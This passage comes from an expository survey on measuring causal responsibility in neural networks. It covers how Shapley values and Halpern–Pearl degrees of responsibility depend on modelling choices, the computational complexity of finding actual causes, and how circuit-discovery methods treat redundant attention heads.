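Describing one component in more detail can change another component's scores. In the spam filter that needs both units, A and B, to make its mistake, A might turn out to consist of two neurons that must both be on. The mistake then requires three components, so B's Shapley value drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although B does exactly what it did before. B's degree of responsibility stays at 1. In the filter where either unit is enough, if A consists of two neurons, each of which is enough, B's Shapley value again drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and so does its degree of responsibility.

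The choice matters in trained models too. Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across inputs far more than circuits of neurons do. They also tested whether a task's circuit matters specifically for that task, by comparing the accuracy lost from ablating it with the average loss from ablating the circuits of five other tasks. Ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more when the components were heads and MLP blocks, but by 29.4 points more when they were neurons. An engineer who studied whole blocks would conclude that unrelated tasks use much the same machinery, while one who studied neurons would conclude that they don't. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 heads and MLP blocks belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, each with thousands of neurons.

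Some researchers prefer learned features to either unit. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a finished model's activations, rewrites them as a long list of these features, few of which are active at once. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of such features were about as task-specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent across inputs.

A large component may also score high because of a minority of its neurons. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, searched GPT-2 for circuits made of components of several sizes at once. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, three earlier methods kept every MLP block. Their method removed half of the blocks and 60 to 74 percent of the MLP neurons, depending on the layer within the block, and the remaining circuit still ranked the right name higher in 95.8 percent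 of the test sentences.

Even a single MLP block can be described in different ways. It computes neuron activations and then mixes them to produce its output, and a circuit can be built from either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two kinds of circuit in Llama 3.1 8B on the task of matching a verb to its subject. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from the outputs.

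A circuit's measured quality also depends on the unit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections that five Pythia language models use to copy a repeated sequence of words. They tested a core set of connections by keeping either only those connections or every outgoing connection of the components they came from. Accuracy was higher when they kept every outgoing connection, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

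### The replacement value

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran the same circuit search with different replacement values. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Replacement value | Connections in the circuit | Shared with the first circuit | Answers that differ from the full model's |
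|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| Activation from another prompt | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Average activation at the same word position | 33 | 14 | 41% |

The counts of shared connections follow from the circuit sizes and overlaps that Méloux and colleagues report. Patching from another prompt gave a subset of the first circuit, and that subset reproduced the model's answers almost as well. Averaging by word position gave a substantially different circuit. On a verb-agreement task, by contrast, the first two replacements gave circuits that differed by one connection, although both disagreed with the full model about three-quarters of the time.

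The replacement value also affects tests of circuits already found. In the largest Pythia model, Makou and colleagues started with the core shared by all kinds of input and added connections found on only one kind. These connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points when activations from another prompt replaced everything outside the circuit, by 14.1 with averages and by 0.4 with zeros. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports equally large differences between models. Its circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function, found by patching from other prompts, scored 0.00 under mean ablation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

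Li and Subramani found that the choice of replacement value mattered less. When they repeated their ablations with averages instead of zeros, the new accuracy losses for heads and MLP blocks correlated with the original ones at 0.97. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one scoring method and 0.80 with the other. Their results probably differ from those of the other experiments because they ablated only the circuit, while the other experiments ablated everything except the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* likewise suggests that the replacement value matters more when the ablation removes more connections. If so, Shapley and Banzhaf values, which average over heavily ablated networks, should depend on the replacement value more than a degree of responsibility that requires only one or two other changes.

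### Where failure begins

To apply the Halpern–Pearl definition or the degree of responsibility to a continuous score, an analyst has to choose a threshold and count any score that reaches it as a failure. Suppose that three parts of a network add 3, 2 and 2 to a harmfulness score, and that ablating a part reduces its contribution to 0. The intact network scores 7, so it fails at every threshold in the table.

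| Threshold | What produces the failure | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley values of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any one part | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | the largest part, or both of the others | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 4 | any two parts | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 5 | the largest part and either of the others | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 6 | all three parts | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

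The network is the same in every row. The largest part's degree of responsibility rises from 1/3 to 1 as the threshold rises, because fewer other parts must be removed before removing it prevents the failure. At a threshold of 5, for example, removing the largest part leaves a score of 4, while removing one of the smaller parts leaves 5, which still counts as a failure. This is the only threshold at which the largest part has a higher degree of responsibility than the others.

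If we apply the Shapley value to the raw score instead, the values are 3, 2 and 2 whatever the threshold. As additivity requires, these are also the sums of the Shapley values for the failure at each whole-number threshold from 1 to 7. (Thresholds 1 and 7 give the same values as 2 and 6.) The raw values therefore don't depend on an arbitrary threshold, but they combine questions that an engineer may need to keep separate. If the network blocks a message when the score reaches 5, the engineer needs to know that removing the part worth 3 would let the message through. The engineer can work this out from the raw values here only because the contributions add up.

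The threshold is not arbitrary when the system already has one. A moderation system, for example, has its own rule for blocking a message, and an analyst explaining a blocked message should use that rule. The choice is harder when people rate a chatbot's answer as more or less harmful and nobody has fixed a threshold in advance.

There is little evidence from trained networks about the effect of moving the line, but Haider and colleagues report a case in which a raw score and a yes-or-no outcome rank two circuits differently. A circuit found by DiscoGP, an earlier method, gave the right name a logit 8.75 higher than the wrong name on average, compared with 5.01 for their own circuit. But it failed to give the right name the higher logit in 6.9 percent of sentences, compared with 4.2 percent for theirs. The two methods use different ablations, and the comparison is between whole circuits,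 so it does not show how much the scores of individual components would change.

### Arguing over the model

If such choices affect the verdict, the verdict may seem arbitrary. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept that claims of actual causation are relative to a model, but argue that people can give reasons for and against a model. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, because the equations describe what interventions would do. The choice of variables is partly subjective. After a serious car crash, a traffic engineer might blame the road's design, an educator the driver's training, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and all three answers can be reasonable.

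The equations of a trained network aren't in dispute, so a disagreement has to be about modelling choices, such as which variables to include. Halpern points out that a model with no variable for smoking can't show that smoking caused someone's lung cancer. Similarly, a model whose only variables are attention heads can't show that an MLP neuron caused an output.

Several of Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines carry over to networks. They suggest adding variables to the model and checking whether the verdict changes. If the verdict settles, that is a reason to accept the version at which it settled, but continued change is a reason to distrust any one version. An analyst could add variables to a network model by splitting blocks into ever smaller groups of neurons. Halpern and Hitchcock expect verdicts to change mainly when the new variables reveal a new causal path, as the "hits" variables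 did for Suzy and Billy. Treating a main head and its backup as one component would similarly hide the path by which the main head suppresses the backup.

They also warn against variables whose values are logically related. Nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so a model shouldn't have a separate variable for each. By the same reasoning, a model of a network shouldn't have separate variables for an MLP block and one of its neurons, since an experimenter can't set every neuron in the block to zero and leave that neuron on.

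The choice of values for each variable also matters. In another of their examples, a stuck door opens only if someone pushes it hard, but any push sets off the alarm. To describe both effects, the variable for the push needs three values: no push, a soft push and a hard push. Similarly, "intact" and "ablated" may be too few values for a neuron that has one effect at moderate activations and another at high ones.

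### What is a normal activation?

Halpern and Hitchcock also use normality to rule out far-fetched contingencies. In their example, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Survival requires either no poison or an antidote, so the example has the same form as the spam filter where either unit is enough, and a definition based only on the equations must treat the two cases alike. Most people would not call the antidote a cause of survival, but such a definition does, because the victim would have depended on the antidote if the assassin had used the poison.

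To separate the cases, Halpern and Hitchcock give every possible state of the model a rank, with 0 for the most normal. The state in which the outcome changes must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Since people rarely poison coffee, this is supposed to exclude the contingency with the poison. But they give rank 1 both to poison without antidote and to antidote without poison, so the contingency is still allowed. Ranking poison as less normal than antidote would exclude it, so changing a single rank can change the verdict.

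Of the kinds of norm that Halpern and Hitchcock list, moral judgments and institutional policies have little bearing on a single activation, but statistical frequency and proper functioning might. By the statistical standard, an activation is normal if the component takes similar values on real inputs. Zero may fail this test, and Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless zero is the component's default value, as it is for sparse autoencoder features. An average can fail too, since a neuron whose activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest never takes its average value of 5. A value copied from another real prompt always passes. Haider and colleagues prefer copied values partly because a search that uses zeros or averages may find how the network compensates for unfamiliar activations instead of the mechanism it normally uses.

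Values that are normal separately can still form a combination that never occurs. In the earlier example, we showed that the main head was a cause by switching it off while holding its backup at zero. Many inputs might leave one head or the other inactive. But when the input contains what the backup needs, the backup switches on whenever the main head is off, so no real input produces the combination used in the test. If we allowed only combinations seen on real inputs, we therefore couldn't identify the main head as a cause. Applying the rule to each component separately would let us do so, but it would also allow other combinations that the network never produces.

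If normality is defined statistically, a component that pushes every output in a harmful direction by the same amount could also never count as a cause, because any other activation would be abnormal. Mean ablation and patching would miss this constant fault too.

Proper functioning is a better standard for such a fault, at least in principle. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a seat belt that breaks in a fatal accident. If the belt was weaker than the law requires, we may call it a cause of the death, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme force, we blame the circumstances. An engineer could likewise compare a component's activation with its activation on a similar prompt that the network handles correctly. That works for faults that appear only on some inputs. For a constant fault, the engineer would need an independent standard for what the component should do, and training doesn't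 provide one for an attention head.

### Choosing the verdict

Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that normality may give the modeller too much freedom. Anyone can deny that something was a cause by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every state that could reveal the dependence. The other modelling choices can be manipulated in similar ways. In the three-part example, an analyst could set the threshold at 5 to blame the largest part, or at 2 to protect it.

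The best reply is that analysts can fix and publish their choices before they measure anything. Makou and colleagues took a step in this direction. They chose the ACDC algorithm's cut-off for each model on a control set of inputs and then applied it to every other set, so separate tuning could not explain differences between the resulting circuits. When they tried the neighbouring cut-offs, the size of the circuits changed by a factor of two to three, but the study's main measure, how well connections found on one kind of input worked on others, changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

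Fixing a choice in advance stops an analyst from picking the verdict after seeing the results, but the choice may still be a bad one. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers justify their settings, repeat the analysis with others, and disclose when a mechanism appears under only one set of choices. They also recommend repeating the search on at least 100 random resamples of the data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if pairs of the resulting circuits share, on average, at least 80 percent of the connections found in either circuit. In their own experiments, the average was 56 percent.

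## How much computation does each method need?

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several settings and 100 resamples, which multiplies an amount of computation that can already be large. Ablating one component takes one run of the network. But an actual cause may be detectable only when the right other components are also ablated or frozen, and each extra component at least doubles the number of combinations. We can use complexity theory to determine how far an algorithm could avoid trying them all.

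### Complexity classes in plain words

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists usually call such problems tractable. Trying every subset of n components takes 2ⁿ steps, which soon becomes impossible. Five classes of harder problems matter here:

- **NP:** a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take much longer. The standard example is satisfiability: can some choice of true and false for its variables make a logical formula true? The choice itself is the proof.
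- **coNP:** a "no" answer has a short proof. An example is whether a formula is false under every choice.
- **D₁ᵖ:** the answer is "yes" only if an NP question and a coNP question both have the answer "yes".
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** a "yes" answer has a short proof, but checking the proof is itself a coNP problem. These questions have the form "is there a choice that works whatever happens next?"
- **#P:** the question is how many proofs there are, for example how many choices make a formula true.

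A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. These results concern the worst case, so particular networks may be easier to analyze.

### Checking a cause and computing its degree

Under the modified definition, an analyst can prove AC2 by naming the components to freeze and the new values for the suspected cause. One run of the network can check this proof, so AC2 is in NP. Minimality (AC3) fails if a smaller part of the cause also satisfies AC2, which can be checked the same way, so AC3 is in coNP. Halpern proves that checking both conditions is D₁ᵖ-complete. For a single component, AC3 holds automatically, and the problem is NP-complete.

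His proof reduces satisfiability to a question about causes. Suppose that a unit S is off, that switching it on would switch on n other units, and that the output is on only when S is on and some formula about those n units is true. To test whether S = 0 is a cause of the output's being off, we switch S on and may freeze any of the n units at their actual value of 0. We can therefore produce any pattern of on and off among them, so S = 0 is a cause exactly when some pattern makes the formula true. Threshold units can compute any logical formula, so a neural network can contain this problem.

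The original definition is harder to check in general because AC2(b) requires the output to stay the same whichever other variables we restore to their actual values, which is the "whatever happens next" part of Σ₂ᵖ. According to *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed in 2002 that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general but only NP-complete in binary models, where every variable has two values. Under the updated definition, checking a single component is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even in binary models, and checking a cause of any size is complete for D₂ᵖ, the counterpart of D₁ᵖ one level up.

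To describe how hard it is to compute the degree of responsibility, Chockler and Halpern use an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately answers any question in a given class. We ask it whether the degree is at least some value, and each answer halves the range of possibilities, so n variables take about log₂ n questions, or eight for 144 attention heads. The questions are in Σ₂ᵖ in general and in NP for binary models. Chockler and Halpern prove that the general problem is complete for the class of problems solvable this way, and cite a companion paper for the binary case.

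Searching for the number therefore takes little computation, but answering each of the eight questions may take a great deal. For a degree of blame over 1,000 inputs, the same method needs up to 8,000 answers. Questions about different inputs don't depend on each other, so separate computers could work on them in parallel.

### Exact Shapley values require counting

A variant of Halpern's network shows why exact Shapley and Banzhaf values are hard to compute. We cut the connections from S to the other n units, so that each unit can be on or off independently. The output is still on only when S is on and the formula is true. Adding S to a coalition changes the output exactly when the units in the coalition make the formula true. The Banzhaf value of S is the number of such coalitions divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it exactly is as hard as counting the formula's satisfying assignments, which is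 a #P-complete problem.

Computing exact Shapley values is also at least as hard as counting successful coalitions. The Shapley value weights coalitions by size, so we need several values to recover the count. We can add 0, 1, ..., n extra units in turn, all of which must be on, compute the Shapley value of S each time, and solve the n + 1 equations for the number of successful coalitions of each size.

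In the worst case, Shapley values are at least as hard to compute as degrees of responsibility, since Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that an oracle for counting would be enough to solve every Σ₂ᵖ problem in polynomial time. But if the components' contributions to a score add up, each component's Shapley value is its own contribution, and one ablation per component is enough to find them all.

### A search through 144 attention heads

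GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. If each of the 144 heads is either intact or ablated, there are 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) coalitions, which is too many to run them all and calculate exact Shapley values.

Finding the heads with a high degree of responsibility takes far fewer runs. Suppose for now that we only ablate heads and let everything else recompute. A head then has a degree of 1/3 or more if ablating it removes the output after we have ablated at most two others. We can find every such head by running each non-empty set of up to three ablated heads:

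144 + 10,296 + 487,344 = 497,784

When ablating a set removes the output, a member of that set is critical if the output survived with that member left intact and the rest ablated. We look this up in earlier results, which needs no new runs, so the search takes about half a million runs per input. Dixit and colleagues' analysis of Mixtral involved about 256,000 states of a much larger network.

| Lowest degree the search can find | Sets of heads to run |
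|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 1/2 | 10,440 |
| 1/3 | 497,784 |
| 1/4 | 17,676,660 |
| 1/5 | 498,685,188 |

The computation needed rises much faster for smaller components. The smallest model that Li and Subramani studied has 229,376 MLP neurons, which form about 26 billion pairs and 2 × 10¹⁵ sets of three.

Freezing heads also increases the number of runs. Under the modified definition's count, a degree of 1/3 allows up to three heads to be ablated or frozen, with at least one ablated, which gives 3,442,440 combinations. The original definition doesn't count frozen heads, so in principle an analyst would have to try freezing every selection of the remaining heads. A compromise that takes less computation is to run each ablated set twice, once with all the other heads recomputed and once with all of them frozen. This takes about a million runs, but it can miss a cause that shows up only when some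 of the other heads are frozen and the rest are recomputed.

### Is there a shortcut for circuits?

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse how much computation is needed when searching for circuits among the neurons of multilayer perceptrons. They distinguish questions about known inputs from questions about every possible input.

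| Question | Known input | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most u neurons produce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Can patching at most u neurons produce a target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Does the output survive every ablation of up to u neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
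| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP. The ablation question is closely related to the degree of responsibility. If the smallest set whose ablation changes the output contains s neurons, each neuron in that set has a degree of 1/s by the ablation count, and no neuron has a higher degree. Deciding whether any neuron has a degree of at least 1/u is therefore NP-complete for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation, including an efficient algorithm that always finds a set whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

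We could search through 144 heads because we only tried sets of up to three. Trying all sets of up to u components out of n takes roughly nᵘ/u! runs, so going from u − 1 to u multiplies the number of runs by nearly n/u. A better algorithm would keep u out of the exponent of n and take, say, 2ᵘ × n² steps. Adolfi and colleagues prove that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist for multilayer perceptrons in general, even if they have few layers and small weights.

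However, their results also suggest that testing whether an output survives ablations is manageable if the analyst considers only a short list of candidate components. In GPT-2 small, for example, the three name movers and eight backup heads have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of intact and ablated. Testing them all gives exact degrees of responsibility, Shapley values and Banzhaf values among those eleven heads, with the rest of the network left intact. Allowing each head to be frozen as well raises the number of combinations to 3¹¹ = 177,147.

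A short list is especially useful where many heads can replace one another. If the right name lost its lead only after all eleven heads were ablated, each would have a degree of 1/11 by the ablation count. The search limited to three heads would find none of them, and the whole model has about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven heads. The results for a short list depend on the list being complete, because a twelfth head that could also supply the name would change them.

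Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier task, finding what they call a quasi-minimal circuit. This circuit produces the output on its own and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons in any order until the output changes, then put the last one back. This quickly gives a contingency, the removal of the earlier neurons, in which that last neuron is critical. But the contingency may be far larger than necessary, and the circuit may contain any number of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the ACDC algorithm, which removes connections one at a time, succeeds partly because it is well suited to this easier task.

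They acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the hard questions easier in practice, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Exact algorithms

An NP-complete problem of moderate size is often solvable, because programmers have spent decades improving general-purpose solvers. In *From Checking to Inference*, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) translated questions about actual causes into two forms that such solvers accept. An integer linear programming solver looks for whole numbers that minimize a total while satisfying linear constraints, and a maximum satisfiability solver tries to satisfy as many logical conditions as it can. For models with more than 8,000 variables, checking a suspected cause took seconds, and finding a cause without a suspect took minutes.

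Those sizes are impressive, but the method requires binary variables and a complete list of equations. Woydt and colleagues point out that it also returns only one smallest cause. An engineer would miss the alternatives and would need further searches to get an exact list of everything responsible.

Woydt and colleagues' algorithm, TrAC, lists every actual cause by working backwards from the absence of the outcome. In the rock-throwing example, the bottle stays whole only if neither rock hits it. Suzy's rock misses only if she doesn't throw, and Billy's rock did not hit. "Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's hit is frozen at 0" is therefore compatible with a whole bottle. The algorithm works out all such compatible states and organises the candidate sets of interventions in a graph called the witness map. It can then test a candidate by looking it up instead of trying each alternative value in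 turn. Woydt and colleagues prove that the list is complete and contains no false causes. However, the computation still grows exponentially in the worst case, and they demonstrated the method only on random binary models with up to 15 variables.

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue computed actual causes with up to 28 variables. They explain a network's prediction by its input features and use a separate causal model to describe how those features affect one another. In their loan application example, high expenses without a high income lead to negative cash flow, so changing the expenses should also change the cash flow unless the analyst holds it fixed.

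Each feature can be changed, frozen or left to follow its equation. With 28 features, that makes 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. The algorithm avoids most of them by testing many at once:

1. Pick a candidate cause and leave the roles of the other features undecided.
2. Calculate a range that must contain the network's output for every choice of those roles.
3. If the whole range preserves the prediction, discard all these choices. If the whole range reverses it, record a cause.
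4. Otherwise, decide the role of one more feature and repeat for both options.

For example, suppose a risk score of 0.5 or more counts as high and the calculated range is 0.55 to 0.8. If ten features are undecided, this single calculation eliminates 1,024 contingencies. The algorithm found all minimal causes within 180 seconds for models with up to 28 features, and for two-thirds of the cases with 30 features. In 68.7 percent of cases there was more than one minimal cause, so a solver that stops after finding one would often give an incomplete explanation.

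In a case study of the US food assistance programme SNAP, Strobel and colleagues also tested the effect of treating the features as independent. The median number of reported causes more than doubled, and 14.9 percent of the reported causes were spurious according to their causal model. That percentage depends on their model being right about the features. The dependencies among a network's hidden components are known exactly, so ignoring them is even harder to justify.

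### Approximate searches

*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses approximate search to handle models with more than two values per variable, random behaviour or unknown equations. Its basic algorithm is a beam search, which builds up interventions step by step and keeps only the most promising ones at each stage. It needs a way to test whether an intervention removes the outcome, and a heuristic that estimates how close each failed intervention came to removing it. A second algorithm uses the causal graph to split the search into smaller ones, and the paper proves that this preserves the set of causes. A third, for random models, takes more samples of the interventions whose effects are least certain, much like the bandit algorithm in Neuron Shapley.

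For hidden components, testing a candidate takes one run of the network, and the logit margin is an obvious heuristic for ranking candidates. If we kept 100 candidates at each stage and extended each by ablating or freezing one more head, GPT-2 small would need roughly 29,000 runs per stage. But the margin may give little guidance in the cases that matter most, where a backup compensates fully for an ablated head. The margin then does not change, and the search may drop that head before reaching the combination that would reveal its effect. When compensation is only partial, as in GPT-2 small, the margin still changes somewhat.

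*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) uses the degree of responsibility to guide a search over regions of an image. The method divides the image into four regions, tries all 15 ways of masking one or more of them, and calculates each region's degree. It then splits every region with a degree above 0 into four smaller ones and repeats the process until the regions are less than a tenth of the image's height or width, or all four have the same degree. Each split takes only 15 runs of the classifier, however many pixels the image has.

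If the object is in the middle of the picture, all four quarters of the first division may matter equally, and the search stops without singling out any region. Chockler and colleagues therefore averaged the results of 50 random divisions. When they tested the method on photographs in which they had covered part of the object, more than 60 percent of its explanations avoided the covering completely, almost 20 percentage points better than the next-best tool. On ordinary photographs with known answers, it located the right region in 72.3 percent of cases, compared with 76.7 percent for the best tool.

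The table compares these exact and approximate methods.

| Method | What it returns | Guarantee | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Pretschner | one smallest cause | exact | binary models, over 8,000 variables |
| Woydt and colleagues | every cause | exact | binary models, up to 15 variables |
| Strobel and colleagues | every cause, with a smallest witness | exact | input features, up to 28 in the causal model |
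| Reyd and colleagues | an approximate list of causes | none | binary, non-binary and random causal models |
| Chockler and colleagues | a score for each pixel | none | regions of photographs |

None of these tests ablated components inside a neural network. The beam search would be the easiest to adapt because it needs no equations. The two methods for binary models would first need a simplified model of the network, such as one with a few heads, each either intact or ablated. Strobel and colleagues' method already propagates ranges through the hidden layers, so a version for hidden neurons seems feasible in small networks. In deep networks, the ranges would probably become too wide to settle many cases.

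The search over image regions depends on two properties that hidden components lack. First, image regions don't affect one another, so the search doesn't need to consider freezing, whereas an early component usually affects later ones. Second, important pixels tend to be close together, whereas neurons with adjacent numbers may have nothing in common. An engineer could still search from layers to heads to neurons, but might discard a block that contains one important neuron.

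### What sampling can establish

A Shapley value is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate with an error bar. Suppose a head's true value for a yes-or-no output is 0.1 and restoring a head never removes the output. After 1,000 random orders, the estimate will be within about 0.02 of the true value 95 percent of the time. For 144 heads, this takes about 144,000 runs. The number of orders needed for a given error does not depend on the number of heads, but halving the error takes four times as many orders. The average head's share is 1/144, or about 0.007, so distinguishing among minor heads takes many more orders than finding the major ones.

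A degree of responsibility, by contrast, depends on the smallest contingency, which random sampling can easily miss. Suppose a head is critical only when two particular other heads are ablated and everything else is intact. Its degree is 1/3, but only about one random order in 1.5 million produces that situation. Sampling pairs of other heads directly is more efficient because there are only 10,153 pairs, but 1,000 random pairs would still have only a 9 percent chance of including the right one.

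If we test 1,000 random pairs and find no witness, we can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of pairs are witnesses, which could still be 30 pairs. Finding a witness proves a lower bound on the degree, but only an exhaustive search or a mathematical bound can prove that the degree is no higher. In their audit of recommendations, Li and colleagues could measure how much random search missed only because they had also run every combination.

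*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* proposes probabilistic causal impact (PCI), which avoids the search for a smallest witness. PCI freezes random sets of variables at their actual values, changes the suspected cause, and averages the effects on the outcome. In one example, a bank rejects all women and checks the credit scores only of men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and gets no loan. Changing only her gender would not help, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her. But if we also freeze the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan. PCI therefore gives her gender a higher score than her credit.

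Under certain conditions, a variable's PCI score is positive exactly when the variable is an actual cause. This isn't guaranteed for an estimate from a limited sample, which can miss a rare witness or average it away. According to the paper, PCI needs at least as much computation as an exhaustive search in the worst case. Favouring small frozen sets can make a witness easier to find. This worked well in the paper's benchmark, where adding more variables to a witness always gave another witness, but that may not be true for hidden components. PCI could in principle run on hidden components, because it needs only a model that allows interventions and reruns, as a neural network does.

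## What does a circuit record about redundant components?

People who study language models usually look for a circuit, and few calculate degrees of responsibility or Shapley values. The search procedure largely determines whether the circuit includes redundant components. The search may omit a component because it is irrelevant to the task or because another component does the same job, and the finished circuit looks the same in both cases.

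### Three standards for a circuit

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the standards that researchers use to judge a circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should behave like the whole network when everything outside it is ablated.
- **Completeness:** the circuit should contain everything that affects the task. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced this standard in 2022, along with the GPT-2 small circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. They required the circuit and the network to respond alike when the same components are removed from both. There are too many sets of components to try, so later researchers often remove the whole circuit from the network and check that performance collapses.
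- **Minimality:** the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. Chen and colleagues measure this as sparsity, based on the share of the network's connections that the circuit includes.

In the spam filter where either unit is enough to trigger the spam label, a circuit containing only unit A is faithful and as small as possible, but it isn't complete. Completeness requires that the filter stop applying the label when we remove the circuit, but B still triggers the label when we remove A from the whole filter.

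### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues explain this conflict by treating each component that receives several inputs as a logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. A small change to one activation function can turn one gate into another. In their toy model, two attention heads each contribute 1 to a total x. The function max(0, x − 1) makes an AND gate, and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) makes an OR gate.

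We can test an input to a gate in two ways. Noising starts from a normal run and ablates the input. Denoising starts from a corrupted run, for example on a prompt with a different answer, and restores the input's activation from the normal run.

| Gate | Ablate one input in a normal run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | the gate switches off | nothing changes |
| OR | nothing changes | the gate switches on |
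| ADDER | the gate's output falls | the gate's output rises |

Ablation finds the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but misses those of OR gates, while restoration finds the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but misses those of AND gates. Most circuit searches use ablation, which is the but-for test.

Such searches differ in which inputs to an OR gate they keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect separately, finds neither input. ACDC drops the first input it tests, because removing it changes nothing. It never restores a discarded connection, so removing the second input would switch off the gate, and ACDC keeps that one. The order of testing therefore determines which input it keeps. EdgePruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep, also keeps one input, because a second would make the circuit larger without making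 it more faithful.

The smallest faithful circuit therefore includes every input of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one input of each OR gate. If we judge completeness by removing the circuit, the smallest complete circuit includes every input of each OR and ADDER gate, but only one input of each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues propose running both the ablation and restoration tests and combining the results. A connection that only ablation finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only restoration finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. This takes about twice as much computation as one test, but far less than trying every combination.

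Their analysis assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. Testing one component at a time can still fail when gates are nested. The moderation network blocks a message if A is on or if B and C are both on. When all three are on, ablating B or C alone changes nothing, because A still blocks the message. When all three are off, restoring B or C alone changes nothing either, because B and C block the message only when both are on. Both tests miss B and C, although each component has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

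### The gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: completing the sentence about Mary and John, choosing a later year for the end of a war, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found with both tests damaged performance more than removing one found with ablation alone, so the combined method gave more complete circuits. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected from the analysis.

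They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. If a search keeps an arbitrary input of each OR gate, different runs should give different circuits. On the task with the names, pairs of 5,000-connection circuits from ACDC differed on an average of 127 more connections when the search used only ablation than when it used both tests. The difference was 509.5 connections for EdgePruning but only 14.5 for EAP, because EAP misses all the OR inputs instead of keeping an arbitrary one.

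In another experiment, Chen and colleagues removed one or two inputs from the same gate. Removing one input from an OR gate had little effect. Removing two inputs did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. These results fit the labels, but they are only partly independent evidence because the labels had been assigned using similar interventions.

The functions of the connected heads are more informative. In the circuit that ACDC found for the names, the inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, fed into one S-inhibition head. The inputs of an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

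We can't tell from these experiments how common redundancy is in GPT-2 small. With ACDC, the numbers of connections of each type were nearly equal, but with EdgePruning there were far fewer AND and OR connections than ADDER connections. The labels also depend on both tests selecting about the same number of connections. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits are no more faithful than existing ones, which makes it hard to show a practical advantage.

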